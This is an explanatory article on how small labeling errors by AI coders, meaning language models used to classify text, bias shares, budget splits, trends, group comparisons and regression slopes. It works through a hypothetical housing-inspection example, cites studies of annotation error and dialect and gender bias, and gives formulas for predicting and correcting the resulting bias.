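# How Small Labeling Errors by AI Coders Bias Aggregate Decisions, and How to Correct Them

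## From single labels to decisions: the basic terms

Misclassification bias is the error in a share, total or trend that arises when someone sorts items into categories, gets some wrong, and counts them as if all were right. Epidemiologists and economists have studied it since at least the 1970s. It affects many more people now that language models do the sorting. Farahat notes in *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) that a researcher who once coded a few hundred documents by hand can now label a million. Companies and public bodies act on the totals.

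### What an AI coder does

An AI coder is a language model or other classifier that assigns items to categories. "Coder" is used here as in content analysis, where people read texts and label them by written rules. To use a language model this way, the user writes a prompt containing the rules, the text, and a request for one label from a fixed list. The model computes how probable each possible continuation of the prompt is and returns a likely one. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, warn that the most likely continuation may not be the correct label.

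Measuring how often the two differ requires reference labels, which are the labels that a careful human or an expert gives to the same items. The items with both an AI label and a reference label form the human-checked sample, also called a validation, gold-standard or calibration sample. This sample is usually far smaller than the set of items that only the AI coder has labeled.

Counting turns labels into statistics. The number of items in a category, divided by the total number of items, is a share; shares by month make a trend, and shares by place make a ranking. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest uses a language model to label a daily sample of content and estimate what fraction of views went to rule-breaking material. The company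 uses these estimates to set goals and trigger alerts. In *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space*, Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to find offers of remote work in nearly 600 million job ads, and two Economic Reports of the President featured the data. Models also help to rate job tasks by whether AI could speed them up. Researchers add up these ratings to get an "exposure score" for each occupation, as *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes. Governments use such scores to design retraining, according to IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*.

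In uses like these, hardly anyone looks at an individual label again. One job ad wrongly marked as remote does little harm by itself. Mistakes matter through their combined effect on the total, where they can add up or cancel out.

### The housing example

A hypothetical housing agency has 100,000 inspection reports, 50,000 from each of two districts, A and B. It wants to split a repair fund of 10 million between the districts in proportion to the number of serious hazards in each. The reports are free text and the agency has no staff to reread them, so an AI coder labels each one "serious hazard" or "no serious hazard".

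The target quantity, which statisticians call the estimand, is the number the decision depends on, calculated as if every item were labeled correctly. Here it is the count of reports in each district that truly describe a serious hazard. The true share is 2% in district A (1,000 reports), 6% in district B (3,000 reports), and 4% across both. A correct split would give A 2.5 million and B 7.5 million.

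The coder flags 90% of the reports that describe a serious hazard, so its sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is 0.90. It wrongly flags 3% of the reports that describe no serious hazard, so its false positive rate is 0.03. Each rate is the same in both districts. Applying these rates to 4,000 reports with a serious hazard and 96,000 without gives four counts, which form a table called the confusion matrix.

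| | AI coder: hazard | AI coder: no hazard | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label: hazard | 3,600 found | 400 missed | 4,000 |
| Reference label: no hazard | 2,880 false alarms | 93,120 correctly passed | 96,000 |
| All reports | 6,480 | 93,520 | 100,000 |

Accuracy is the fraction of all labels that are right, which is 3,600 plus 93,120 out of 100,000, or about 97%. Sensitivity is calculated from the first row (3,600 of 4,000, or 90%) and the false positive rate from the second (2,880 of 96,000, or 3%). Precision is calculated from the first column and is the fraction of flagged reports that belong in the category (3,600 of 6,480, or 56%). Nearly half of the reports flagged as serious hazards are therefore harmless, even though the coder wrongly flags only 3% of harmless reports. This happens because harmless reports outnumber hazardous ones by 24 to 1, so 3% of them comes to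 2,880 reports, compared with 3,600 correctly flagged hazards.

The agency sees only the bottom row, from which it computes a measured share of 6.48%. The true share is 4%. A share computed this way, by treating every AI label as correct, is called an uncorrected estimate. Here it is too high by 2,480 reports, or 62% of the true number. This excess equals the 2,880 false alarms minus the 400 misses, because each false alarm adds a report to the count and each miss removes one. Machine learning researchers call the uncorrected method "classify and count", and *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) traces its bias to the same difference. Because of this error, the agency gives district A more than a million of the fund that would otherwise go to district B.

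The job-ad data offer a real parallel. Hansen and colleagues tested their coder on 4,050 short passages from ads. Human readers had marked nearly 30% of the labeled passages as offering remote work, and on that mix the coder's precision was 0.97. In the full body of ads, only about 2.27% of passages offer it. When the team recomputed precision for that share, holding sensitivity and the false positive rate fixed, it fell to 0.63. The same calculation gave 0.48 to 0.55 for four general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The 0.63 is rough because the 2.27% is the coder's own uncorrected count, and because the team had stocked the test set with confusing phrases such as "nursing home", which probably makes the false positive rate look higher than it is on ordinary text.

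### Why a larger pile of labels does not help

Someone who distrusts the 6.48% could label more reports, which would reduce sampling error but not bias. Sampling error is the chance variation that comes from looking at some items and not others, so another batch of reports would give a slightly different share. Bias is the gap between the target quantity and the average estimate over many batches, and it does not depend on batch size.

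A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that allows for sampling error. A method for computing 95% intervals should produce ranges that contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Its coverage is the percentage of samples in which the range actually contains the true value.

Suppose the reports come from a much larger housing stock with the same 4% share of hazards, and the agency can choose how many reports to label. The usual formula for a share then gives the following intervals, each centered on the average measured share of 6.48%.

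| Reports labeled | Typical 95% interval | Coverage of the true 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7% to 11.3% | about 88% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% to 8.0% | about 9% |
| 10,000 | 6.0% to 7.0% | practically zero |
| 100,000 | 6.33% to 6.63% | practically zero |

With 100 reports, the interval is so wide that it usually contains the true share anyway. With 100,000, the agency would publish 6.5%, plus or minus 0.15 points, but the true share is about sixteen times that margin away. The formula measures how much the share of flagged reports varies from batch to batch. It doesn't account for the 3% of harmless reports that the coder flags in batches of any size, so more data only narrows the interval around the wrong number.

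The same holds for more complicated statistics. In *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024) showed this for regressions with machine-made labels as inputs. In the setting they analyzed, the uncorrected intervals have the right width but are centered on the wrong value. Researchers concerned about such labels had mostly focused on the width. Farahat tested the problem on 35,618 LinkedIn job ads, using a language model's labels of which jobs were remote to estimate how much more those jobs paid. In 200 resamples, each as large as the full dataset, the uncorrected 95% interval never contained the true value. Practitioners face the problem too. Dobi and colleagues report that when label quality limits the Pinterest metric, a larger daily sample alone does not make the metric more convincing, and the team has to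 rework the prompt and bring in human checks.

### Why accuracy is the wrong summary

Vendors and research papers usually describe an AI coder by its accuracy, which limits how far off its measured share can be. The housing coder makes 3,280 errors in 100,000 reports, so even if every error went the same way, its measured share would be off by only 3.28 percentage points. An agency might accept an error that large for a category that holds half of all items. But if hazards make up 4% of reports, the measured share could be anywhere from 0.72% to 7.28%.

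High accuracy is easy to reach when a category is rare. In the housing example, a rule that labels every report hazard-free would be right 96% of the time, less than one percentage point below the AI coder, but it would find no hazards. Hansen and colleagues included such a rule in their comparison. Remote-work passages made up 2.27% of the total, and the rule's error rate was 0.02, the same as that of the general-purpose language models.

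Because of this weakness, researchers often report other scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, and does not count correctly passed items. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two coders beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Both give a low score to the rule that passes everything. But false alarms and misses both lower these scores, whereas in a total they offset each other. A third coder, which makes as many errors as the housing coder but splits them evenly between false alarms and misses, illustrates the difference.

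| Coder | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy | F1 | Kappa | Measured share (true: 4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing coder | 2,880 | 400 | 96.7% | 0.69 | 0.67 | 6.48% |
| Evenly divided errors | 1,640 | 1,640 | 96.7% | 0.59 | 0.57 | 4.00% |
| Passes everything | 0 | 4,000 | 96.0% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

An agency that chose by F1 or kappa would reject the coder with the correct total. Farahat's job ads provide a real example. Compared with the employers' own entries on remote work, which also contain mistakes, the language model made about 300 false positives and 2,600 misses, while an older, smaller classifier made about 2,700 and 2,500. The language model was more accurate, at roughly 92% against 85%, but it undercounted remote jobs by about 2,300, while the older classifier overcounted them by only about 200.

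A coder can also get the total right while mislabeling many items. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three small open models label 500 tweets, of which 43.0% were hate speech by the reference labels. One model, Zephyr, labeled exactly 43.0% as hate speech, although it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones. These errors canceled out because each kind affected about 68 tweets. The other two models put the share at 75.2% and 70.6%. In a second task, on tweets about abortion, two of the models had clearly different F1 scores, averaged over the categories (0.65 and 0.55), but both put the share of opponents at 43.9%, compared with 67.5% by the reference labels. These models are small and now old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models, but errors can cancel out with any imperfect coder.

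It is also fragile. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) points out that counting labels can be exactly right under particular test conditions but is still unsound for any imperfect classifier. For example, if the coder with evenly divided errors has the same two error rates in both districts, it counts 1,427 hazards in district A, which has 1,000, and 2,573 in district B, which has 3,000. Its city-wide total is exactly right, but using its district counts would still misdirect about a million of the repair fund.

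High scores on the usual measures are useful evidence about AI labels, but much less so than their prominence in papers and sales material suggests. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labeling tasks from published social science with 18 language models, collected 13 million labels and tested 2,361 hypotheses on them. With the best models in their study, the AI labels led to a different conclusion from the reference labels for about 31% of the hypotheses. Better labeling performance lowered the risk of a different conclusion, but it accounted for only 8% of the variation in risk that the team could explain. Agreement among human coders on a task had no correlation with the risk. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, object to accuracy and kappa on similar grounds, because a single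 score combines errors that affect the final analysis in different ways.

Checking precision alone is a common shortcut, but it also overlooks some errors. A reviewer reads a sample of the flagged items and counts how many are right, which is quick because few items are flagged, but doesn't show how many the model missed. Farahat's language model would have passed this check easily, since nearly everything it flagged was a remote job. It had still missed 55% of the remote jobs, which were among the many unflagged ads that the reviewer wouldn't have read.

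## Working out the error in shares, comparisons and budgets

The agency can predict how far off a total will be with one formula that combines the coder's sensitivity, its false positive rate and a rough estimate of the true share. It can also use the formula to find the error in anything it calculates from shares, such as a budget split or a trend.

### The measured-share formula

Two kinds of report end up in the agency's count. Some describe a serious hazard that the coder found, and they make up sensitivity × true share of all reports. The rest are false alarms, which make up false positive rate × (1 − true share). Adding the two gives the measured share:

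measured share = sensitivity × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

For the housing coder this is 0.90 × 4% + 0.03 × 96%, which gives the familiar 6.48%. Subtracting the true share leaves the bias, which is again false alarms minus misses:

bias = false positive rate × (1 − true share) − (1 − sensitivity) × true share

Rearranging the first formula turns it into a straight line:

measured share = false positive rate + (sensitivity − false positive rate) × true share

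For the housing coder, the measured share is 3% + 0.87 × true share. The coder would report 3% even if there were no hazards, and each percentage point of real hazards raises the measured share by only 0.87 points.

| True share | Measured share | Measured ÷ true |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00% | – |
| 0.1% | 3.09% | 30.9 |
| 1% | 3.87% | 3.87 |
| 2% | 4.74% | 2.37 |
| 3% | 5.61% | 1.87 |
| 4% | 6.48% | 1.62 |
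| 6% | 8.22% | 1.37 |
| 23.1% | 23.1% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 46.5% | 0.93 |

The coder overcounts rare categories and undercounts common ones. At one true share in between, false alarms and misses cancel:

true share at which the errors cancel = false positive rate ÷ (false positive rate + 1 − sensitivity)

For the housing coder this is 0.03 ÷ 0.13, or 23.1%. The same error rates can therefore make a coder count too high or too low, depending on the material.

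This explains why the small model Zephyr got the share of hateful tweets exactly right in Kotte's test despite making many mistakes. Zephyr's errors cancel at a true share of 43.1%, and 43.0% of the test tweets happened to be hateful. In a collection where 5% of tweets were hateful, the same error rates would give a measured share of 26%.

The problem is an old one in official statistics, and Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms*, trace its study to a 1954 paper by Bross. They write the formula as a matrix product, which extends it to any number of categories. Each category's measured share is the sum of the shares the coder assigns to it from every true category. Suppose the agency also had a category for minor defects, which made up 30% of reports. A coder that labeled one in ten minor defects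 "serious hazard" would add 3 percentage points to the measured share of serious hazards.

If both error rates come from the same items that the coder counted, the formula holds exactly. Usually they come from somewhere else, such as a published benchmark or last year's sample. The prediction then assumes, as Meertens and colleagues state, that the chance of an error depends only on an item's true category. Under the same assumption, one can correct the count by solving the formula for the true share. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) does this for a model that rates other models' answers.

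### Rare categories

If only 0.1% of reports described a serious hazard, 100,000 reports would include 100 that did. The coder would find 90 of them and add 2,997 false alarms, for a total of 3,087, about 31 times the true number. Better sensitivity would not help, because a coder that found every hazard but raised as many false alarms would report 3,097. Halving the false positive rate would lower the count to about 1,590, still about 16 times the true number.

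For a rare category, the relative error in the estimated share is roughly the false positive rate divided by the true share. Dobi and colleagues derive the same result for Pinterest's estimates of rule-breaking content. When the true share is 0.1%, even a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flagged items wrong, and with a sensitivity of 0.90 the estimate is 90% too high. The team therefore tunes its prompt to minimize false positives while keeping sensitivity at or above a set minimum.

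Dobi and colleagues add that the content Pinterest wrongly flags is rarely harmless. Expert reviewers find that most of it comes close to breaking the rules, so an inflated series still reflects a worse experience for users. That is a fair reason to accept the metric for triggering alerts, but a weaker one for using it to measure the amount of rule-breaking content or to allocate money.

### Splitting a budget

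The housing coder counts 2,370 hazards in district A and 4,110 in district B. District B therefore gets 63.4% of the repair fund when it should get 75%, a loss of about 1.16 million. District A receives about 3,660 per real hazard and district B about 2,110, although a correct split would give both 2,500. The typical sampling error here is much smaller, at about 60,000.

Under the straight-line formula, each district's count equals 3% of its reports plus 0.87 times its hazards. With 50,000 reports, each district would have a count of 1,500 even if it had no hazards. Across the two districts that makes 3,000, or 46% of the total count. In effect, the agency allocates 4.6 million of its 10 million by the number of reports each district files and the rest by hazards.

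Filing more reports then brings a district more money. If district A filed 100,000 reports, with the same 1,000 hazards among them, its count would rise to 3,870 and its share of the fund would rise from 36.6% to 48.5%. A district office could learn this without knowing anything about error rates, by noticing that its funding rises when it inspects more sound buildings.

Misses do not distort a split in this way. Suppose a coder raised no false alarms but found only half of the hazards in each district. It would count 500 in A and 1,500 in B, and the fund would be divided correctly. But its total would be half the true number, making it a poor guide to how many repairs the city needs. An agency therefore has to decide whether it needs a split or a total before choosing a coder.

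### Cut-offs and trends

Suppose the city sends an emergency team to every district where more than 5% of reports describe a serious hazard. A district with a true share of 3% has a measured share of 5.6%, so it gets a team it does not qualify for. A district reaches the cut-off when its true share is (5% − 3%) / 0.87, or about 2.3%, so in practice the city sends a team to every district with a true share above 2.3%.

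If the cut-off were lowered to 2%, every district would cross it, including one with no hazards, because the measured share never falls below 3%. For common categories, the measured share is too low. A district would need a true share of 42.5% to cross a 40% cut-off, so some districts that should qualify would miss out.

The same 3% floor also shrinks measured percentage changes over time. If hazards fell by half, from 4% of reports to 2%, the measured share would fall from 6.48% to 4.74%, a drop of only 27%. Even if the city repaired every hazard, the measured share would fall by just 54%. An evaluation based on percentage change would therefore understate the effect of a successful repair program by about half.

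The change in percentage points is closer to the truth, with a measured change of 1.74 points and a true change of 2. False alarms appear in both years, so most of them cancel when one year is subtracted from the other, but not in a ratio. An agency that has to publish uncorrected trends would do less harm by reporting them in percentage points.

### Differences between groups

Hazards are 4 points more common in district B than in A, but the measured difference is 3.48 points. If the coder has the same error rates in both groups, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by a factor, which is sensitivity minus the false positive rate (0.87 here). Statisticians call this shrinkage "attenuation", and it also affects regression slopes.

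Both kinds of error bring the two counts closer together, because false alarms can occur only among items outside the category and misses only among items inside it. District A has more harmless reports, so it gets more false alarms, while B has more hazards for the coder to miss. Apart from sampling error, the districts stay in the same order as long as sensitivity exceeds the false positive rate. Ratios shrink much more than differences. B's true share is three times A's, but its measured share is only 1.7 times A's.

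A factor of 0.87 is mild. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) gives an example with a weaker coder, whose sensitivity is 0.50 and false positive rate is 0.05. In the example, a value such as security appears in 14% of sentences in party manifestos and 6% in news. The coder measures 11.3% and 7.7%, which shrinks the difference from 8 percentage points to 3.6. The average of the two groups hardly changes, from 10% to 9.5%, so someone who checked only the overall share would see little wrong.

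Their tests on real text found shrinkage of this size. They used a trained classifier to count 19 values in 14,569 sentences from news and manifestos, originally written in nine languages, and compared its counts with expert labels. They set the classifier's thresholds so that its total number of labels was within 1% of the experts' total, but differences between languages still shrank to 58% of their size on average. However, a different team of experts coded each language, and some of those differences reflect the teams' habits.

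The factor can fall almost to zero. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as content moderators, reports that a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged on average 92% of harmful content but also 85% of harmless content. At these rates the factor is 0.07, so a true difference of 10 points between two forums would appear as 0.7 points.

### Error rates that differ between groups

So far we have assumed that the coder makes errors at the same rates everywhere. When the rates differ between the groups, periods or outcomes being compared, the error is differential, and it can create an apparent difference where none exists.

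Suppose hazards make up 4% of reports in both districts and the coder finds 90% of them in each. Inspectors in district B write longer reports that mention more minor faults, and the coder's false positive rate is 0.04 there but 0.02 in district A. The measured shares are then 5.52% in A and 7.44% in B, a gap of 1.92 points. The standard error of this gap, the typical size of its chance variation, is about 0.16 points. The gap is about twelve times as large, so it would be statistically significant on any ordinary test. If the city split its fund by these counts, A would lose about 740,000.

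A check on the whole city would not reveal the problem, because the confusion matrices for the two districts add up to exactly the one in the original example. Only separate error rates for A and B show the difference.

When the true shares are equal, the size of the false gap is:

false gap = difference in sensitivity × true share + difference in false positive rate × (1 − true share)

For a category that makes up 4% of items, a difference in false positive rates changes the gap between the districts' measured shares 24 times as much as an equal difference in sensitivity. The coder's sensitivity would have to differ by 48 points between the districts to produce the same gap of 1.92 points.

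Differential error can also reverse a comparison. If the true shares are again 2% in district A and 6% in district B, but the false positive rate is 0.06 in A and 0.02 in B, the measured shares would be 7.7% in A and 7.3% in B. Differential error can reverse a trend too. If hazards fell from 4% to 2% while the false positive rate rose from 0.03 to 0.05, the measured share would rise slightly, from 6.5% to 6.7%.

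Measured changes over time are especially suspect in long-running statistics. Meertens and colleagues note that statistical offices often train a model once and use it for a long time, because hand-labeling new data every month or quarter costs too much. Their analysis assumes that error rates stay stable between neighboring periods even as the true share changes. They consider this reasonable when the category causes the evidence, as a disease causes symptoms. It is less plausible when a new report template, a change in slang or a model update changes the text the AI coder reads or how it labels that text.

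### How much error rates vary in practice

Yeste and Rosso measured both rates separately for manifestos and news. One of their 19 values, "Universalism: concern", covers equality and justice. Their classifier wrongly flagged this value in 8.1% of the manifesto sentences that did not express it, and in 2.8% of such news sentences. It found 55% of the true cases in manifestos and 41% in news. With these false positive rates, a value that appeared in neither kind of text would still seem 5.3 percentage points more common in manifestos.

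The classifier generally raised more false alarms for a value in the genre that expressed it more often. This exaggerated the differences between genres and nearly offset the usual shrinkage, so the differences kept 96% of their size on average. Yeste and Rosso attribute this to luck and warn that the errors may not cancel in another collection. In a single run, Gemma-2-9B, a small language model in the same study, got one comparison backwards. Experts found that 6.9% of manifesto sentences and 2.1% of news sentences expressed the value of excitement and novelty, but the model's labels gave 1.7% and 4.9%.

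Newer models make fewer errors, but their error rates can still differ between groups. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (September 2026), Wang and Song gave four current models test sentences in which only the name of the targeted group changed. All four scored above 0.95 on balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and the fraction of non-hateful sentences correctly passed. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for a third model. The fourth missed only two hateful statements about women.

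The models' explanations suggest why. In 22 of the 30 sentence patterns where Hy4 Preview missed hate against women, its explanation treated the statement as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, but cited protected status when the same sentence named another group. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. A platform that measured abuse with such a model would underestimate abuse against women relative to other groups. The size of the error is uncertain because Wang and Song used constructed sentences rather than real posts.

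They also found that differences in false positives between groups mostly disappeared when they compared identical sentences. The differences came from slurs that some groups have reclaimed, which the test set includes only for those groups. This matters for judging whether a model treats groups alike, but a count can still be wrong, because real posts also contain these slurs and the false positives they cause are added to the total.

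Dialect has larger effects. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote pairs of short texts with the same content, one in Standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English. Averaged over 19 models, the share of texts labeled angry was 15 points higher for the African American Vernacular English version, and the share labeled toxic was 9 points higher. Törnberg had no reference labels, so we can't tell which version the models labeled correctly. But if both versions should get the same label, the whole gap is differential error. These two tasks used only 20 pairs, all written for the experiment. In a separate test, changing only a person's name usually moved the average by less than 5 points.

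*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) compares models' emotion labels with human labels. The best-performing models produced more false positives for anger and disgust, and fewer for joy, in texts with many features of African American English. Two models based on GPT-4o-mini missed joy in these texts 3.5 to 4 times as often as in General American English. A city that used either model to compare the mood of neighborhoods would overestimate anger and underestimate joy where more people write in this dialect.

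The size and direction of labeling errors also depended on the language in *Universal NER v2* (2026), which tests how well models mark names of people, places and organizations. In Hebrew and Korean, three language models marked 30% to 60% fewer names than human annotators did. Such errors would carry over into a count of how often the news in each country mentions foreign companies.

Large differences between models turn into differential error when two offices use different models, or when one office switches partway through a series. The three small models in Kotte's audit had opposite biases. On offensive language, Zephyr missed 72.9% of offensive tweets and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others, a pattern Kotte calls leniency bias. Mistral missed 31.2% and wrongly flagged 16.5%. If 20% of tweets were offensive throughout, a switch from Zephyr to Mistral would more than triple the measured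 share, from 7.9% to 27.0%.

On hate speech, Mistral and the third model, Qwen, flagged more than half of the harmless tweets, which Kotte calls overcorrection. On abortion, all three models shifted tweets from "against" to neutral, and Zephyr underestimated the "against" share by about 40 percentage points. Kotte suspects the later stage of training, when developers shape how a model responds, but the three models differ in too many ways to establish the cause.

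Other tests show the same division between models. In *Safety-Flag*, the small model OLMo-2-7B erred in the opposite direction from Llama-3.1-8B. It flagged 10% of harmless content and missed 54% of harmful content. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) compared two families of models on sexism in Arabic comments. Their average F1 scores were close, at 0.799 and 0.771, but the two families made opposite errors. The errors were concentrated in comments on which the human annotators had disagreed, so some of them are debatable.

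Differences in error rates are sometimes too small to matter. In *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), linguists used a language model to study how the use of the verb "consider" has changed. They found 14 errors in one of their two labeling tasks, spread over ten decades, and error rates between 0% and 1.52% in different kinds of text. Errors this rare could hardly produce a large false trend, although 14 errors are too few to estimate a separate rate for each decade.

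*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) looked at a different kind of group, the demographic groups of the human annotators. In two of three datasets, the model disagreed with each group about equally often. In the third, it disagreed with 38% of the labels from Black annotators and 23% to 30% of those from other ethnic groups.

These studies show that differential error is common enough to check for, but an agency could not apply their error rates to its own coder. Several used old or small models, and some used artificial texts chosen to expose differences. The direction of the error also changed with the model and the task. The housing agency would therefore have to measure its own coder's error rates in districts A and B.

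### When AI labels serve as the answer key

AI labels can also bias the evaluation of another system. Hospitals that want to test software for reading scans need to know which patients had the disease. Having experts review every scan is expensive, so hospitals may use a language model to extract diagnoses from the radiologists' reports. They then score the software against those labels.

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated the effect of labeling errors with 10,000 patients. Suppose 1,000 of them have the disease, and the language model labels all 1,000 correctly but also labels 10% of the 9,000 healthy patients as diseased. If its labels serve as the answer key, the key lists 1,900 cases. A perfect scan reader detects the 1,000 real cases and correctly calls the other 900 healthy, but those 900 count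 as misses against the key. The reader's apparent sensitivity is therefore 1,000 ÷ 1,900, or 53%.

The paper's abstract gives a false positive rate of 5% for the 53% figure, but the results section gives 10%, which matches the arithmetic. At 5%, the perfect reader would appear to find 69% of cases. Apparent sensitivity falls further as the disease becomes rarer. If only 1% of patients had it, a 5% false positive rate in the answer key would reduce a perfect reader's apparent sensitivity to 17%.

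A perfect scan reader's apparent sensitivity equals the precision of the answer key. If the housing agency tested a flawless new coder using its present coder's labels as the answer key, the new coder would seem to find only 56% of hazards. Its apparent false positive rate would barely rise. In the simulation with 10% disease, the perfect reader's apparent specificity (the fraction of healthy patients it correctly clears) stayed above 98%. When 90% of patients had the disease, the pattern reversed, and an answer key that missed 10% of cases reduced apparent specificity to about 53%.

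Because of this, a hospital could reject a good product, or lower its alarm threshold to fix a sensitivity problem it does not have. Testing more patients does not solve the problem. Chavoshi and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations for each setting with a scan reader whose true sensitivity was 95%. When 10% of patients had the disease and the answer key had more than 5% false positives, every estimate of the reader's sensitivity fell below 95%.

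The simulation assumes that the scan reader and the language model make unrelated errors. If the scan reader were trained on labels from the same language model, it might repeat the model's mistakes, and its agreement with the answer key would make it look more accurate than it is.

The error rates in the simulation are realistic, and in practice they may differ between patients. Labeling tools for chest X-ray reports, including ChatGPT-4, reached accuracies of roughly 92% to 94% in a comparison covered by AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays*. All four tools made the most errors for patients over 80, with an average error rate of 15.8%. A scan reader that worked equally well at every age could therefore appear less accurate for the oldest patients when judged against these labels.

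## Working out the error in regression results

Besides shares, the housing agency may want to know whether hazards are more common in older buildings, how much a hazard adds to repair costs, or whether visits from a repair crew reduce tenants' complaints. Analysts answer such questions with regression, which estimates how much an outcome changes with an explanatory variable. This estimate is called a slope, or coefficient. If the explanatory variable has only two values, such as hazard and no hazard, the slope is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes. A regression can also include controls, which are variables the analyst holds constant to compare similar cases.

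An AI label can serve as the outcome, the explanatory variable or a control. The same labeling errors do different damage in each role.

### The classical theory

Statisticians first worked out the effect of measurement error for numerical measurements. Suppose the AI coder rates the severity of defects on a scale, and the agency regresses repair costs on the ratings. Classical errors-in-variables theory treats each rating as the true value plus an error. It assumes that the errors average zero and are unrelated to the true value and to anything else that affects the outcome.

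A least-squares slope is the covariance of the explanatory variable and the outcome, divided by the variance of the explanatory variable. Under the classical assumptions, the errors add nothing to the covariance but add their own variance to the denominator:

estimated slope = true slope × true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)

If true severity has a standard deviation of 10 points and the errors have one of 5, the factor is 100 ÷ 125, or 0.8, and the slope shrinks by a fifth. This happens because the ratings are more spread out than the buildings' real condition, so the same difference in costs covers a wider range of ratings. Fang and colleagues explain that a constant error, such as rating every building five points too high, doesn't change the slope. Classical error in the outcome also leaves the slope unbiased, but it makes the estimate less precise.

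The formula also applies to shares, even when every label is right. Battaglia and colleagues illustrate this with an index of economic policy uncertainty, which economists compute as the share of a month's newspaper articles that contain certain terms. Because the number of articles is limited, this share is a noisy estimate of the underlying rate. Suppose the agency compares neighborhoods whose underlying hazard rates average 4%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 100 reports per neighborhood, a regression on the observed hazard share recovers only 51% of the true slope. With 1,000, it recovers 91%. The noise depends on the average, across neighborhoods, of one divided by the number of reports, so a few neighborhoods with very few reports can cause much of the bias.

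### Why a yes/no label does not fit

A yes/no label, coded as 1 or 0, cannot meet the classical assumptions because its error depends on the true value. The economist Dennis Aigner made this point in 1973, in *Regression with a binary independent variable subject to errors of observation*. An error can only change a 0 to a 1 for items outside the category, or a 1 to a 0 for items inside it. The housing coder's average error, for example, is +0.03 for harmless reports and −0.10 for hazardous ones.

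The classical attenuation formula then gives the wrong answer. If a category holds half of all items and the coder mislabels 10% of the items inside it and 10% of those outside it, the formula predicts that an explanatory variable's slope shrinks to 71% of its true value, when the correct figure is 80%. In the housing example the two figures happen to be close, at 54% and 55%.

A common remedy for classical error, measuring the same thing twice and using the second measurement as an "instrument", fails too. Using an instrument here means keeping only the variation that the two measurements share. This recovers the true slope when the errors are classical and unrelated. With two yes/no coders that both have the housing coder's error rates and make unrelated mistakes, it gives the true slope divided by 0.87, which is 15% too steep. *Estimating Linear Regressions with Mismeasured, Possibly Endogenous,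 Binary Explanatory Variables*, by Frazis and Loewenstein, shows how to get consistent estimates from instruments in this setting, and how to bound the slope under weaker assumptions.

### The label as the outcome

When the agency compares hazard rates between districts, the AI label is the outcome variable. If error rates are the same in every district, the 3% floor in each district's measured share cancels, and the measured difference is 0.87 times the true difference.

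The same factor applies to every slope in a linear regression with this outcome, including one with several explanatory variables. If the true risk of a hazard rises by 1 percentage point with each decade of a building's age, the regression estimate is 0.87 points. This requires the error rates to depend only on whether a report describes a hazard, and not on the building's age or anything else in the regression.

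Logistic regression, the usual alternative for yes/no outcomes, does worse when the category is rare. It works with odds, the share with a hazard divided by the share without. The true odds of a hazard are 3.1 times as high in district B as in district A, but the measured odds are only 1.8 times as high. The logistic coefficient is the logarithm of this ratio, so it falls from 1.14 to 0.59. This 48% loss is far larger than the linear model's loss with the same labels.

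### The label as the explanatory variable

Suppose each report covers one building, and the agency wants to know how much a serious hazard adds to yearly repair costs. Yearly repairs average 5,000 for buildings with a hazard and 1,000 for the others, so the true slope is 4,000. The regression compares the buildings the coder flagged with those it did not, and because the coder makes errors, each group includes some buildings with a hazard and some without.

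Among flagged buildings, 55.6% have a hazard, so their average cost is 1,000 + 0.556 × 4,000, or about 3,222. Among unflagged buildings, 400 of 93,520 have one, or 0.4%, so their average is about 1,017. The estimated slope is the difference, about 2,205, which is 55% of the true slope. In general:

estimated slope = true slope × (precision − share of true members among items labeled negative)

Here the factor is 0.556 − 0.004, or 0.55. This assumes that the hazards the coder missed cost as much to repair as those it found, and that the buildings it wrongly flagged cost as little to repair as other harmless buildings.

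The same coder's errors thus shrink the agency's estimated slope by 13% when the label is the outcome and by 45% when it is the explanatory variable. In the first case, the regression still compares the right groups, and only the share measured in each group is wrong. Errors in an explanatory label put some cases in the wrong group, and the size of the resulting bias depends on how common the category is.

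| True share | Slope kept, label as outcome | Slope kept, label as explanatory variable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 87% | 3% |
| 1% | 87% | 23% |
| 4% | 87% | 55% |
| 10% | 87% | 76% |
| 50% | 87% | 87% |
| 90% | 87% | 52% |

When a category is rare, false alarms make up a large part of the flagged group. When the category's true share is 90%, misses make up nearly half of the unflagged group, which has the same effect.

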